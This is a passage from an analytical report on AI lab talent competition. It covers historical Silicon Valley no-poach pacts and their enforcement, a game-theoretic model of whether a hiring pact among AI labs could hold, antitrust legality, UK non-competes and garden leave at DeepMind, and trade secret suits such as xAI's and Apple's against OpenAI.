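| Apple and Google | February 2005 | No recruiting from each other |
| Apple and Adobe | May 2005 | No soliciting of any employee |
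| Google and Intel | 2005 | No cold calls |
| Google and Intuit | April 2006 | Google would not cold-call 18 Intuit employees, and from June 2007 any of them |

### How the companies enforced them

A second *In re* order (Koh, 2014) gives more detail on enforcement. Google drew up a formal "Do Not Call" list, which Schmidt approved. When a colleague asked Schmidt about sharing it with competitors, he preferred to do so orally because he didn't want to "create a paper trail over which we can be sued later".

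The companies losing people did much of the policing. Their chief executives complained directly to the recruiting company's chief executive. In 2006, for example, Jobs told Schmidt that Google's phone software group was recruiting from the iPod team. Google's recruiting director investigated and reported finding no breach.

After a Google recruiter contacted an Apple employee in 2007, Google fired the recruiter within the hour to set a "public example". Schmidt apologised to Jobs, who forwarded the message to Apple's human resources department with a smiley face. Schmidt also had a recruiter fired for approaching an eBay executive, and he promised Intel's chief executive, Paul Otellini, that he would fire anyone who called into Intel.

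A company could still influence where people worked after they had left it. In 2006 Google was planning an engineering centre in Paris under Jean-Marie Hullot, an Apple engineer, and asked Steve Jobs for permission to hire him. Jobs agreed. Two weeks later, Google asked about hiring four of Hullot's colleagues. Three had already left Apple, and the fourth had given notice. Jobs said he would "strongly prefer" that Google not hire them, and Google abandoned its plan for the Paris centre.

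### Who refused, and how the pacts ended

In August 2007 Jobs proposed a pact to Edward Colligan, chief executive of the device maker Palm, and threatened to sue over patents if Palm refused. Colligan replied that the idea was "not only wrong, it is likely illegal". Jobs pointed out that Apple could spend much more on lawyers, but Colligan still refused.

Facebook also refused to join a pact. It was recruiting from the team that kept Google's services running, and in March 2008 Google's recruiting director suggested proposing a mutual "Do Not Call" agreement. Bill Campbell, who advised Google, wanted a truce too. Facebook went on hiring, and in 2010 Google raised the base salaries of all its salaried staff by 10%. Google's pacts kept Apple and Intel from cold-calling its employees but did not restrain Facebook, a newcomer that had never joined.

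By then the Justice Department had been investigating for about a year. *Justice Department Requires Six High Tech Companies to Stop Entering into Anticompetitive Employee Solicitation Agreements* announced a settlement in 2010 with Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar. The department objected that the pacts covered every kind of job, everywhere, with no end date, far more than any joint project could have needed. The companies admitted no wrongdoing but accepted a five-year ban on any agreement that would stop anyone from competing for employees. Lucasfilm settled separately, and eBay settled in 2014, according to *Justice Department Requires eBay to End Anticompetitive "No Poach" Hiring Agreements*.

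The government got no money for the workers, who had to sue for their lost pay. Their expert put the loss at about $3 billion. Antitrust law triples damages automatically, so the companies risked owing more than $9 billion if they lost at trial. In 2014 Koh rejected a $324.5 million settlement with Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel as too small. In a further *In re* order, Koh (2015) gave preliminary approval to a new settlement.

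### Why they lasted

The pacts saved the companies money every year they held. Pixar's president, Edward Catmull, testified that soliciting each other's staff "messes up the pay structure". A better offer to one person could also raise everyone else's pay, since the companies tried to pay similar employees similar amounts.

The people who ran the pacts also knew each other well. Campbell chaired Intuit's board and was co-lead director of Apple while he advised Google, and Otellini sat on Google's board while he ran Intel. Koh noted that Jobs or Campbell had made or helped arrange every pact in the case. A company that suspected a breach could therefore get an answer quickly, often within a day.

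Jobs's threats were also believable. Chizen feared that without an agreement Jobs would "deliberately poach Adobe just to prove a point", with extraordinary pay packages for its best Mac engineers. But when somebody did break the rules, the companies usually responded with an investigation or a dismissal and kept the pact. Otellini complained about Google's recruiting in 2006 and 2007 but did not end Intel's agreement. If the companies had treated every suspected breach as final, their pacts would probably have collapsed within a year or two.

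These cases may make hiring pacts look more durable than they are. A pact that ended after three months would have done little harm and left few emails, so it would be less likely to end up in court.

### When a pact can enforce itself

Courts do not enforce illegal agreements, so a lab would keep to a secret hiring pact only if it gained more by keeping it than by breaking it. Economists model this as a repeated game. In a simple version with two labs, each gets *C* per round while both keep the pact. A lab that breaks it gets *D* in that round, after which the pact ends and each lab gets *P* per round. Each lab values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now, so if δ is 0.95, a payoff of 10 next round is worth 9.5 now.

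Keeping the pact is worth *C* + δ*C* + δ²*C* and so on, which adds up to *C*/(1 − δ). Breaking it is worth *D* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). The pact can therefore hold if

δ ≥ (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *P*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *C* is 3, *D* is 5 and *P* is 1. The threshold is then 2/4, or 0.5, so even fairly impatient labs could keep the pact. But if a breach could win a decisive lead that raised *D* to 20, the threshold would be 17/19, or about 0.89.

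Labs also care less about the next round if they doubt there will be one. If a lab would otherwise give the next round a weight of 0.95 but thinks there is a 30% chance that the race will end first, that weight falls to 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67. The table compares this weight with the threshold in several variations.

| Case | *C* | *D* | *P* | Threshold | Can it hold at 0.67? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
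| Ordinary breach | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Breach wins a decisive lead | 3 | 20 | 1 | 0.89 | No |
| Ordinary breach, but the other lab also retaliates with lawsuits | 3 | 5 | −1 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Ordinary breach that stays hidden for two rounds | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.71 | No |
| Ordinary breach, but the pact sends staff to outsiders | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.75 | No |

The pact could survive even a 47% chance that each round would be the last if breaking it brought only an ordinary gain, but it would fail once that chance rose above about 6% if a decisive lead were at stake. Apple and Adobe could expect to compete for many more years no matter who hired a given engineer. An AI lab has much less reason to keep its word if it believes the next breakthrough will settle the race, which is also when a supporter of restraint would most want the pact to hold.

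A fixed end date would also make a pact less stable. In the final round, the labs would have no future cooperation to protect, so each would break the pact. If they all expect that, they have no reason to keep it in the round before either, and so on back to the start. People often cooperate more than this reasoning implies, but a pact that the labs review and renew would be more likely to hold than one that ends on a known date.

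Meeting the condition makes a pact possible, but doesn't ensure that labs will choose it. They also need to gain from it. Anthropic gained far more engineers from DeepMind in 2025 than it lost, so it could easily do better in an open market than under a pact. Its *P* would then be higher than its *C*, and the threshold would be above 1, which a lab couldn't meet however patient it was. Anthropic might still join to save on pay or because it thought the pact would reduce danger, but DeepMind would have much more to gain.

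### Policing a pact among AI labs

Moves between AI labs are easy to see. OpenAI confirmed Lilian Weng's return within a day or two, and data companies use public information to track thousands of less famous researchers. A lab also knows when one of its own people has left. If a lab openly hired someone in breach of a pact, the other labs would therefore usually notice soon.

Offers are harder to detect, because many never lead to a move. A researcher might use an offer to seek a raise from her employer, or she might turn it down quietly. A Google employee complained that counter-offers were impossible to keep secret, since the people who got them told colleagues and competitors. Similar gossip would expose some breaches of a pact among AI labs, but it would also lead to false accusations.

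Unsolicited applications would be an even bigger loophole. Many leading researchers have worked together, and one of them can mention an opening to a friend, who then applies as if unprompted. Labs could close the loophole by refusing to hire each other's staff, whoever made the first approach. That would be much easier to enforce than a ban on cold calls, but much harsher on researchers. The Lucasfilm and Pixar rule was milder, but it meant telling a worker's employer that she was looking for another job. Under such a rule, a researcher who objected to her lab's conduct might not dare to apply elsewhere.

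A pact would also have to cover the hiring of whole teams. A lab could hire the staff of a start-up full of its rival's former researchers, much as Microsoft did with Inflection. A researcher could also leave one lab, start a company and sell it to another lab a few months later. To prevent this, the pact would have to specify how long a member must wait before hiring someone who had left another member. Google's abandoned Paris centre shows how far such a rule could reach if one powerful member got to interpret it.

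Labs outside a pact always gain from it, because its members stop bidding against them for some of the best people. Staying out, as Facebook did, becomes more attractive as more labs sign. Outside recruiting does not necessarily make a pact less stable, since a member that would lose the same people anyway is no worse off for having joined. But if the pact itself causes researchers to join outsiders, as in the last row of the table, members get less from keeping it. If one member then left to compete with the outsiders, the others might soon follow.

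### Whether a safety purpose would make it legal

American law treats a no-poach agreement that serves no wider collaboration as illegal, even if no one can prove that it did harm. The 2010 case was civil, but in 2016 the Justice Department announced that it would prosecute such agreements as crimes, and it repeated the warning in January 2025 in guidelines issued with the Federal Trade Commission. The department has lost most of the no-poach cases it took to trial. A safety purpose would probably not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

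A narrower agreement would have a better chance. Suppose two labs lend each other staff to test their models for dangerous abilities, and agree not to recruit those people until the testing ends. A court might accept the hiring restriction as a reasonable part of a useful project. The Silicon Valley companies also claimed that their pacts supported collaborations, but Koh found no document that connected any of the pacts to one. A clause limited to a few dozen testers would be easier to defend, though it would do little to slow the spread of methods or ease the race between labs.

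Congress could change antitrust law to allow a no-hire pact, but the reforms lawyers have proposed for AI safety cover other kinds of cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, suggests amending a 1993 law on joint research so that labs could agree to temporary pauses when they discover a specific danger. He also supports a draft bill that would let them exchange information or assistance to reduce the risks of frontier models. If a law required labs to restrain hiring, they would not break antitrust law by complying, but their pact would no longer be voluntary.

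### Coordinating on pace instead

Dario Amodei proposed a different kind of coordination in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators in the labs, industry coordination on how fast AI advances, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let the evaluators in.

In its charter, OpenAI already promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building very advanced AI first, and to start helping it. But Felstead points out that the charter gives no clear criteria for when this would apply, so nobody could tell whether OpenAI had broken the promise.

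Felstead analyses a more detailed scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on that model and similar ones, and the other developers do the same once they hear about it. They resume only after finding adequate precautions. In one version, all the developers use the same outside auditor, who tells them when to pause.

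A hiring pact would be easier to verify than either Amodei's proposal or this scheme, at least if it banned hires outright. Anyone can find out where a well-known researcher works, but outsiders can't easily tell how much computing power a lab is putting into an unreleased model or what that model can do, and tests can miss an ability. Evaluators inside the labs would help a lot if they could see the most advanced work and report what they found. They would matter even more alongside a hiring pact, because labs would no longer learn about each other's progress from new recruits.

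Coordinating the pace of development affects risk much more directly than a hiring pact does. If labs delay a dangerous ability by six months, they have that much longer to prepare for it. A hiring pact helps only if fewer moves between labs slow the spread of dangerous methods or reduce race pressure, and it might do neither. In Gan's illustrative model, a common limit on capability research removed most of the risk of catastrophe, and a plausible hiring pact seems unlikely to have a comparable effect.

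Labs would find an agreement to slow AI development harder to keep than a hiring pact. A hiring pact would save them money on pay, while slowing down would reduce their sales and might lose them the lead. The gain from cheating would therefore be larger, closer to the 20 in the example than to the 5. Such an agreement would depend heavily on catching breaches early, before a lab that secretly sped up could gain a decisive lead. The savings on pay would make a hiring pact easier to keep, but they are also a reason to doubt labs that say they want one for safety.

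Both kinds of agreement raise legal problems. Felstead thinks a contract between labs to pause development could be illegal in itself, because it restricts what competitors produce. He sees a somewhat better case for using a common auditor with objective tests, and little legal risk if each lab decides to pause without an agreement. Governments could remove the problem by making the limits compulsory.

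Labs can build trust in ways that don't harm researchers, which weakens one possible argument for a hiring pact, that keeping a small promise would make it easier for labs to keep a big one. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Felstead suggests that labs could extend these tests to unreleased models, which would also give them practice at the inspections that an agreement on pace would need.

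## Non-compete clauses and garden leave

Where the law allows, a lab can slow its researchers' departures by writing a delay into their contracts, as Google DeepMind does in Britain. It does not need a pact with its rivals to do this.

### Two kinds of delay

Garden leave and non-competes start at different times and forbid different things. A researcher on garden leave is still a paid employee, serving out her notice at home, so she may not work for anyone else, even a university. A non-compete begins when the job ends and bars her only from working for competitors, so she could teach or work in another industry. In Britain, people are usually unpaid during a non-compete, according to The Irish Times' *The career costs of non-competes* (2026).

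Employers can also use garden leave followed by a non-compete. Damien Couture, a trader in London, served 12 months' notice at Jump Trading, which then sued him over a further non-compete of up to a year. He spent almost £1 million on lawyers before reaching a settlement that let him stay at his new firm. An English court may consider time already spent on garden leave when it decides whether a non-compete is reasonable, according to Goodwin Procter's *UK Non-Competes* (2026).

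### Google DeepMind's contracts

In April 2025, former DeepMind employees described the company's British contracts to Business Insider. According to TechSpot's summary, people without management duties who worked on major projects such as Gemini often had six-month non-competes, while senior researchers could have year-long ones. Some spent the time on garden leave with full pay. It is unclear how many staff had these terms, or how many would have had to wait without pay. Terms also vary; Edward Hughes, who left DeepMind to co-found the London start-up Inherent, had three months of garden leave.

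Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who was then a vice-president at Microsoft, called DeepMind's non-compete contracts an "abuse of power". He wrote that DeepMind employees contacted him "in despair" every week to ask how to escape the contracts, and he urged people not to sign them, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025). Microsoft competes for the same researchers, so de Freitas had a professional interest in weaker clauses. But former employees made similar complaints anonymously. One called a year "forever in AI" and asked who would hire somebody who couldn't start for that long.

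Google replied that its contracts were "in line with market standards" and that it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests in sensitive work. Whether the terms are standard depends on the market. DeepMind's clauses look mild compared with those of top London hedge funds, which often make portfolio managers wait 18 months to two years, but severe compared with the terms at Californian labs, which cannot enforce non-competes. Google defended the clauses on commercial grounds and did not claim that they made AI safer.

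### The law in late 2026

English courts enforce a non-compete only if it goes no further than is reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate business interest, such as confidential information. The law sets no maximum length for the restriction and no minimum salary for the employees it can bind, and it does not generally require employers to pay people during the restriction. A researcher may therefore not know whether her clause is valid until a judge rules on it, and she might prefer to wait until it expires rather than risk a legal bill like Couture's.

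British governments have considered reforming non-compete clauses for a decade. A review in 2016 led to no change. In 2023 the government promised a three-month limit, but it lost power the following year without passing one, as Mondaq's *Government Announces Reform To Non-competes In Employment Contracts* (2026) recounts. The Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) set out options including a complete ban, a ban for workers paid below a certain salary, and a limit on length that could be shorter for large employers.

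On 9 October 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham pledged legislation to stop non-competes from hindering hiring by promising start-ups. The government repeated the pledge in the autumn Budget, and Goodwin Procter expects details in early 2027. Any change will need an act of Parliament, according to Akin's *Non-Competes* (2026). Until then, the existing rules apply to DeepMind's contracts.

The reform might not shorten the wait by much, because employers can delay people in other ways. Some adopted longer notice periods and garden leave after the 2023 proposal. The start-up founders whose letter preceded Burnham's promise wanted limits on those too, and he said the government would look at restrictive practices more widely. Employers could also use shares to discourage people from joining competitors. Burges Salmon's *Non-compete Reform* (2026) describes a hypothetical executive who gets £2 million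 for her shares if she retires, but only £1 million if she joins a competitor within six months. Even if a new law voided her non-compete, the move could still cost her £1 million.

California has banned non-competes since 1872, and in 2023 it extended the ban to agreements made elsewhere. A researcher who moves from London to San Francisco can therefore ask a Californian court to disregard the non-compete clause in her British contract. An English court might still find that she had broken the contract and award damages.

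American federal law has no general ban on non-competes. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, adopted a rule in April 2024 that would have banned nearly all new ones and voided most existing ones. In August 2024, about two weeks before the rule was due to take effect, a federal judge in Texas set it aside nationwide, holding that the agency lacked the power to make it. The commission dropped its appeal in September 2025 and turned to challenging individual employers' non-competes.

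That leaves the matter mainly to the states, whose laws differ widely. California, Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma ban almost all non-competes, while Florida passed a law in 2025 that allows some to last four years. A lab that wanted long non-competes could base its researchers in Florida, if they agreed to live there and sign.

### What a delay achieves

A researcher's knowledge becomes less valuable to a rival while she waits. If its value halves every *h* months, the share left after *t* months is 2^(−*t*/*h*). The table's two half-lives are assumptions, because nobody has measured how fast AI know-how loses value.

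| Length of delay | Value left if it halves every 4 months | Value left if it halves every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 59% | 84% |
| 6 months | 35% | 71% |
| 12 months | 13% | 50% |
| 24 months | 2% | 25% |

The shorter half-life might suit recent results, such as the best data mixture for a particular model. Such a result loses value when the next model needs a different mixture, or when rivals find something as good. The longer half-life might suit tacit skill, because a researcher can use it on the next model too. That skill may fade without practice or become less useful as methods change, but this probably takes longer.

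Early months of delay achieve more than later ones, especially for recent results. If a result's value halves every four months, the first six months of delay remove about 65% of its original value and the next six remove only about 23%. Doubling DeepMind's shorter restriction would therefore double the researcher's wait but much less than double the effect. A three-month restriction, the limit proposed in 2023, would still remove 41%.

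English law protects an employer's confidential information, but an employer cannot use a non-compete merely to stop someone from using her general skill. Couture, who supports non-competes of up to a year despite his own case, argues that what people remember after a year is "skill and experience" and no longer precise enough to be confidential. Confidential information and general skill are hard to separate in practice, and Goodwin Procter notes that this difficulty can justify a non-compete where a confidentiality clause would not protect the employer well enough.

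A method can lose commercial value without becoming less dangerous. Suppose a lab finds a way to make models much better at breaking into computer systems. A year later the method may be worth little to a rival, because every lab already has it, but it is as dangerous as before and more people can use it. A delay helps safety only if it keeps the method from rivals for longer or gives people time to prepare defences.

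Leaks through other channels limit that benefit. In an earlier illustration, a rival would take 4 months on average to learn a method through publications, theft and other channels alone. At that rate, the rival would have a 78% chance of getting the method before a researcher finishes 6 months of leave. If better security raised the average to 12 months, the chance would fall to 39%.

A delay also slows AI development by leaving researchers idle. Suppose four labs employ 4,000 researchers in total, and 200 a year move between them. If each waits six months, about 100 are idle at any time, or 2.5% of the workforce. After the first six months, each lab receives recruits at the same rate as before, but their knowledge is older. The effect on the overall pace of development would probably be small unless the idle researchers were unusually important or the clauses discouraged many others from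 moving.

### What DeepMind's losses show

In June 2026, Noam Shazeer left DeepMind for OpenAI and John Jumper left for Anthropic. Their departures don't prove that DeepMind's non-compete clauses are ineffective, because whether either man had an enforceable one depends partly on which law governed his contract, and that is not publicly known. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions*, discussed both men's possible motives but did not mention any restriction on their next jobs.

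Shazeer had returned to Google in 2024 as part of a deal in which Google licensed technology from his Californian start-up, Character.AI, for a reported $2.7 billion. If California law governed his employment, an ordinary non-compete would have been void. But California allows some restrictions on people who sell a business, so the deal may have included one. His case is therefore weak evidence about the British clauses.

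Jumper is a more promising test, because Nobel Prize Outreach's *John Jumper* lists him at Google DeepMind in London when he won his prize in 2024. But he could have moved or signed a new contract before he left. Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic* reports that he said he would join Anthropic "after taking some time to recharge", which might have meant a holiday, garden leave or both.

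Delaying Jumper's move to Anthropic could have been valuable to Google because of his most recent work. *Nobel prize winner John Jumper to leave Google's DeepMind for Anthropic* (Roy, Love and Metz) reported that he had moved from protein research to AI coding tools, where Google was struggling to compete with Anthropic. If he knew Google's latest plans for those tools, a delay of even a few months would have made those plans less useful to Anthropic. His experience of leading the AlphaFold team would have lost much less of its value in that time.

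If both men had strict non-competes, the clauses could still have worked as intended despite the June announcements, since a researcher can resign in June and not start until December. To tell whether they did, one would need to know when each man began work and whether Google had shortened or waived his wait.

The wider figures are just as hard to interpret. Most people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, so the clauses did not stop people from joining close rivals. But those figures include people outside Britain, and more people might have left without the clauses.

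The clauses may also affect which rivals hire the researchers. TechSpot reported that some DeepMind employees regretted losing jobs at start-ups that would not wait for them. A lab with billions of dollars can hold a place open for a year, but a start-up may run out of money first. Jacomo Corbo, who founded the start-up PhysicsX, was negotiating over a recruit's 15-month non-compete when he told the Financial Times that such delays had made him consider hiring more in America. Strict clauses could therefore keep know-how from new British companies while barely inconveniencing large labs such as Anthropic.

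Researchers could learn much more from Google's personnel records than from the famous cases. They would need each employee's job, place of work, resignation date and start date at the next job, as well as the law governing the contract, the length of any restriction and whether it was paid. They could then compare London and California staff on the same projects, before and after DeepMind tightened its British contracts. If resignations in London fell relative to California, the clauses probably discouraged people from leaving. If resignations held steady but the gap before the next job grew, the clauses mostly delayed people from starting new jobs.

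British reform could provide another test. If a new limit on non-compete clauses applied only to contracts signed after a certain date, researchers could compare people hired shortly before and after that date. They would have to watch for candidates who put off signing until the limit applied. To learn whether the clauses made AI safer, they would also need evidence beyond personnel records of whether the clauses delayed rivals in gaining dangerous abilities.

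### Leave designed for safety

Most commercial restrictions work poorly as safety measures because they give the former employer too much control. The employer can enforce a non-compete against someone who knows its business plans but waive one for someone who knows a dangerous method. English courts also judge a non-compete by the employer's business interests, so they might not accept public safety as a reason for a longer one. A law could create a separate kind of leave for safety, with different rules on pay, permitted work and exemptions.

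Full pay during garden leave would compensate researchers for some of what they lose and discourage labs from holding people without good reason. If a researcher earns $2 million a year including shares, six months of leave costs $1 million. A lab would pay that only if it expected a larger commercial benefit. It might therefore put someone who knew how to serve customers at lower cost on leave, but let someone who knew a dangerous, unprofitable technique join a competitor immediately. A public body would have to choose who was covered, and perhaps share the cost.

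Compulsory pay would go beyond the reforms Britain has been considering. Mondaq's *UK* reports that the 2025 working paper did not include it among the options. France already makes employers pay part of a worker's salary during a non-compete, so the idea is workable.

**A waiver for safety work or public service** would let a researcher on leave do useful work, such as testing models for a government or a non-profit like METR, as long as she did not pass her old lab's methods to a competitor. The waiver should probably not cover safety jobs at rival labs automatically. People who make models safer often work closely with people who make them more capable, and a lab could call a recruit a safety researcher to get her sooner. The waiver could cover such jobs if outside evaluators could check what she worked on.

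**An exemption for people who leave over safety** would preserve more of their threat to quit, but it could release someone with dangerous knowledge to a less careful lab. The law could let that person join another developer immediately while barring them from using or disclosing specified methods. It would also have to define what counts as a safety concern. In October 2026 two DeepMind researchers, Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, resigned over Google's military work, which some people would call a safety issue and others a political or moral objection.

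English law offers two partial models for the exemption. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any contract term to the extent that it stops a worker from making a legally protected disclosure. In *General Billposting v Atkinson* (1909), the House of Lords held that an employer who had wrongfully dismissed a manager could not hold him to his non-compete. A new law could similarly cancel a lab's right to impose leave if the lab punished a researcher for raising a safety concern. To spare her months of waiting, the law could release her after two weeks unless the lab persuaded a tribunal that her claim was baseless.

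Parliament may get to consider such a rule. The government is consulting separately on whistleblower protection until 8 January 2027, including on whether to let workers report more kinds of wrongdoing (Farrer & Co, *Employment Law Reform*, 2026). Ministers could coordinate that work with their plans for non-competes.

The law would also need to protect researchers' speech during leave. Some British DeepMind contracts barred staff for life from criticising Google. After protests, Google said in November 2026 that it had removed the ban on criticism after employment from new hires' terms, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. An executive had also told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. But someone on garden leave is still an employee, so any ban on criticism during employment could keep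 her quiet for up to a year after she resigns. By then, the lab might have released the model she wanted to warn people about.

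## Trade secret lawsuits against departing researchers and their new employers

A lab in California cannot use a non-compete to stop a researcher from taking another job, but it can sue if she takes trade secrets with her. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* said companies are turning to these suits because they compete fiercely for AI engineers and have few other ways to protect AI technology as intellectual property. A legal commentary on Mondaq describes disputes over departing employees' handling of data as a replacement for non-competes.

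### What a plaintiff must prove

American companies can sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The plaintiff must show that it took reasonable steps to protect a valuable secret, and that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used the secret through improper means, such as theft or persuading someone to break a duty of confidentiality. A rival that discovers the same method independently has not violated the act.

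A researcher who takes no files still remembers what she learned at her old lab. Many American courts accept the theory of inevitable disclosure, under which someone who moves to a similar job at a competitor cannot help using what she knows. Her old lab could ask a judge to keep her out of the job even though she had done nothing wrong.

California courts reject the theory of inevitable disclosure. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a state appeals court reasoned that it would in effect turn an employment agreement into a non-compete, which California does not allow. In *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), another held that possessing a trade secret without using it is not misappropriation. According to a second commentary on Mondaq, federal judges applying California law therefore want specific facts about what the defendant did, and won't infer misuse just because someone has moved to a similar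 job at a competitor.

The federal act also forbids judges from attaching conditions to someone's new job merely because of what that person knows. There must be evidence that the person threatens to misuse a secret. Trade secret law in California therefore does little to stop the spread of tacit skill, the kind of know-how that a ban on joining a competitor does most to contain.

### xAI's suits against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

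In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives left xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for OpenAI. xAI alleged that two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had copied source code and other confidential material around the time they accepted their offers. In August, xAI sued Li, a senior engineer, claiming he had admitted stealing secrets about its Grok chatbot, and a month later it sued OpenAI.

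xAI quickly got an order that barred Li from taking any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information. OpenAI then withdrew his job offer.

On 24 February 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI but gave xAI three weeks to amend its complaint. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Lin did not decide whether anyone had stolen anything. She found that xAI had described what its former employees did before they joined OpenAI, but not what OpenAI did. xAI alleged that departing employees had talked to the same OpenAI recruiter on Signal and downloaded xAI's material while they were negotiating, but not that OpenAI had received the material, put it into its systems or made anyone's job depend on handing it over.

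xAI also argued that OpenAI was responsible for its employees' conduct, as employers sometimes are. Here the earlier victory hurt xAI. Because the order had kept Li from starting work, xAI could not plausibly claim that he had used its secrets on OpenAI's behalf.

xAI asked for a six-month pause to investigate, which OpenAI called an attempt to "bully" former employees. Lin refused, saying that xAI should have investigated before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

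In March xAI filed a new complaint with more detail about Li's recruitment. Lin dismissed it on 15 June and did not allow another amendment. She regarded it as a routine part of hiring to ask Li about his past projects and work out where he would fit best. She wrote that treating such questions as an attempt to obtain secrets could make employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). xAI had also failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

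The ruling ended only the suit against OpenAI. It did not decide xAI's separate case against Li or whether he took the code.

Lin's reasoning protects ordinary hiring, since a different result would have made it risky to interview anyone from a competitor. But it also gives labs a reason not to check what recruits bring with them, because a lab that never asks for secrets and never learns that a recruit has brought some is hard to hold liable. If regulators wanted labs to check recruits' devices for stolen files, they would probably have to require it.

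AI companies also find it unusually hard to prove that a rival used their secrets. A company may learn that a competitor copied its customer list when its customers start getting calls, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a lab trained its latest model with a stolen method. The plaintiff also cannot demand internal records until its complaint survives a motion to dismiss. The Mondaq commentary suggests looking for external signs such as an unexpected jump in capability, but that would be weak evidence because AI models often improve suddenly for other reasons.

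### Apple's suit against OpenAI

Apple's case concerns consumer hardware, so it involves no dangerous AI method. But it shows what a stronger complaint contains and how a court may respond before trial. Tang Yew Tan, one of many former Apple employees at OpenAI, spent 24 years at Apple and now runs OpenAI's hardware division.

On 10 July 2026, Apple (2026) filed a complaint accusing Chang Liu, an engineer who had left for OpenAI in January, of keeping a work laptop and exploiting a login bug to download dozens of confidential files. Apple also alleged that Liu had advised a former colleague on which unreleased products to study before her OpenAI interview and how to copy files without alerting Apple's security team. According to Apple, Tan told candidates to bring real Apple parts to interviews for "show and tell", and OpenAI asked them for prototypes and design files.

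At the start of August, Apple asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would stop OpenAI from using the information until the case ended. Apple also said that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*.

In *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), OpenAI said that it neither had nor wanted Apple's secrets, and that Tan had always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information. It blamed Liu's continued access on Apple's failure to cut off people who leave, and it published messages in which Apple employees asked him for help after his last day, including with files and technical details as late as March. The messages don't explain why Liu would have needed to download dozens of files for himself, and they are unrelated to what OpenAI asked candidates to bring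 to interviews.

In an October ruling on early requests for evidence, Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over interview guides and scripts. He also let Apple question Liu and Tan under oath and read private messages between Liu and a colleague. But he refused early access to OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries, according to Infobae's *Un juez ordenó a OpenAI entregarle a Apple sus registros de contratación* (2026).

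At a hearing on 14 October, Davila said he was "highly likely" to side with Apple and issue an injunction. OpenAI then promised not to use the disputed information while the case continues. The promise is voluntary, but Davila can enforce it. OpenAI must also make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. Davila called Apple's request to inspect every device and repository containing its secrets a "huge ask", and Apple's lawyer agreed to focus on a small number of people.

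Hours before that hearing, OpenAI made a similar accusation against Apple. It said someone who left Apple for OpenAI and returned six months later had sent more than 100 confidential OpenAI files to personal accounts and presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. OpenAI's counterclaims, filed on 27 November, also accuse Apple of pressing shared suppliers to limit their work for OpenAI, according to Mint's *OpenAI vs Apple*. Apple said it had found no evidence that it had obtained OpenAI's information this way, and called the counterclaims an attempt to distract from its own case. *Apple vs OpenAI* (2026) notes that neither company has proved its allegations of theft and that the trial is due to begin on 19 July 2027.

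The counterclaims could matter to people who never handled confidential files. OpenAI objects to a clause that stops former Apple employees from recruiting their old colleagues for a year. It also argues that Apple's contracts define confidential information so broadly that they could stop people from using ordinary professional skills. If that is right, Apple has been using confidentiality agreements to get some of the effect of non-competes, which California prohibits.

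### Why Apple got further than xAI

Apple alleged specific acts by OpenAI and its hardware chief, the kind of allegation Lin found missing from xAI's complaint. Apple alleged something very close to explicit instructions to bring confidential material, which the Mondaq commentary on Lin's February ruling had listed among the facts that might save xAI's case.

Apple also had better evidence, because it had found messages on laptops it owned and could examine its own server logs. OpenAI and the two former employees say Apple's case relies on unauthorised monitoring of Liu's personal messages, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Files Counterclaims Against Apple In Hardware Secrets Case* (2026). Even if the court accepts some of that evidence, few labs will find a departing researcher's conversations on a device they control.

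An AI lab might also struggle to repeat Apple's success because a competitor's use of its secrets can be harder to detect. Hardware secrets often involve physical parts and outside manufacturers, who can notice that a competitor is using a familiar technique, while a better way to schedule a training run leaves no such trace. Davila never had to rule on the injunction because OpenAI made its promise first, so other judges do not have to follow his remark.

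### Whether the threat of a suit stops people from moving

A threat to sue can discourage people from taking files or from changing jobs at all, depending on how accurately employers choose whom to sue. Suppose, using invented numbers, that moving is worth $200,000 to an engineer and fighting a lawsuit would cost her $1 million. If her old lab sues 40% of leavers who took files and 2% of those who did not, her expected legal cost is $400,000 with files and $20,000 without them, so she moves without the files.

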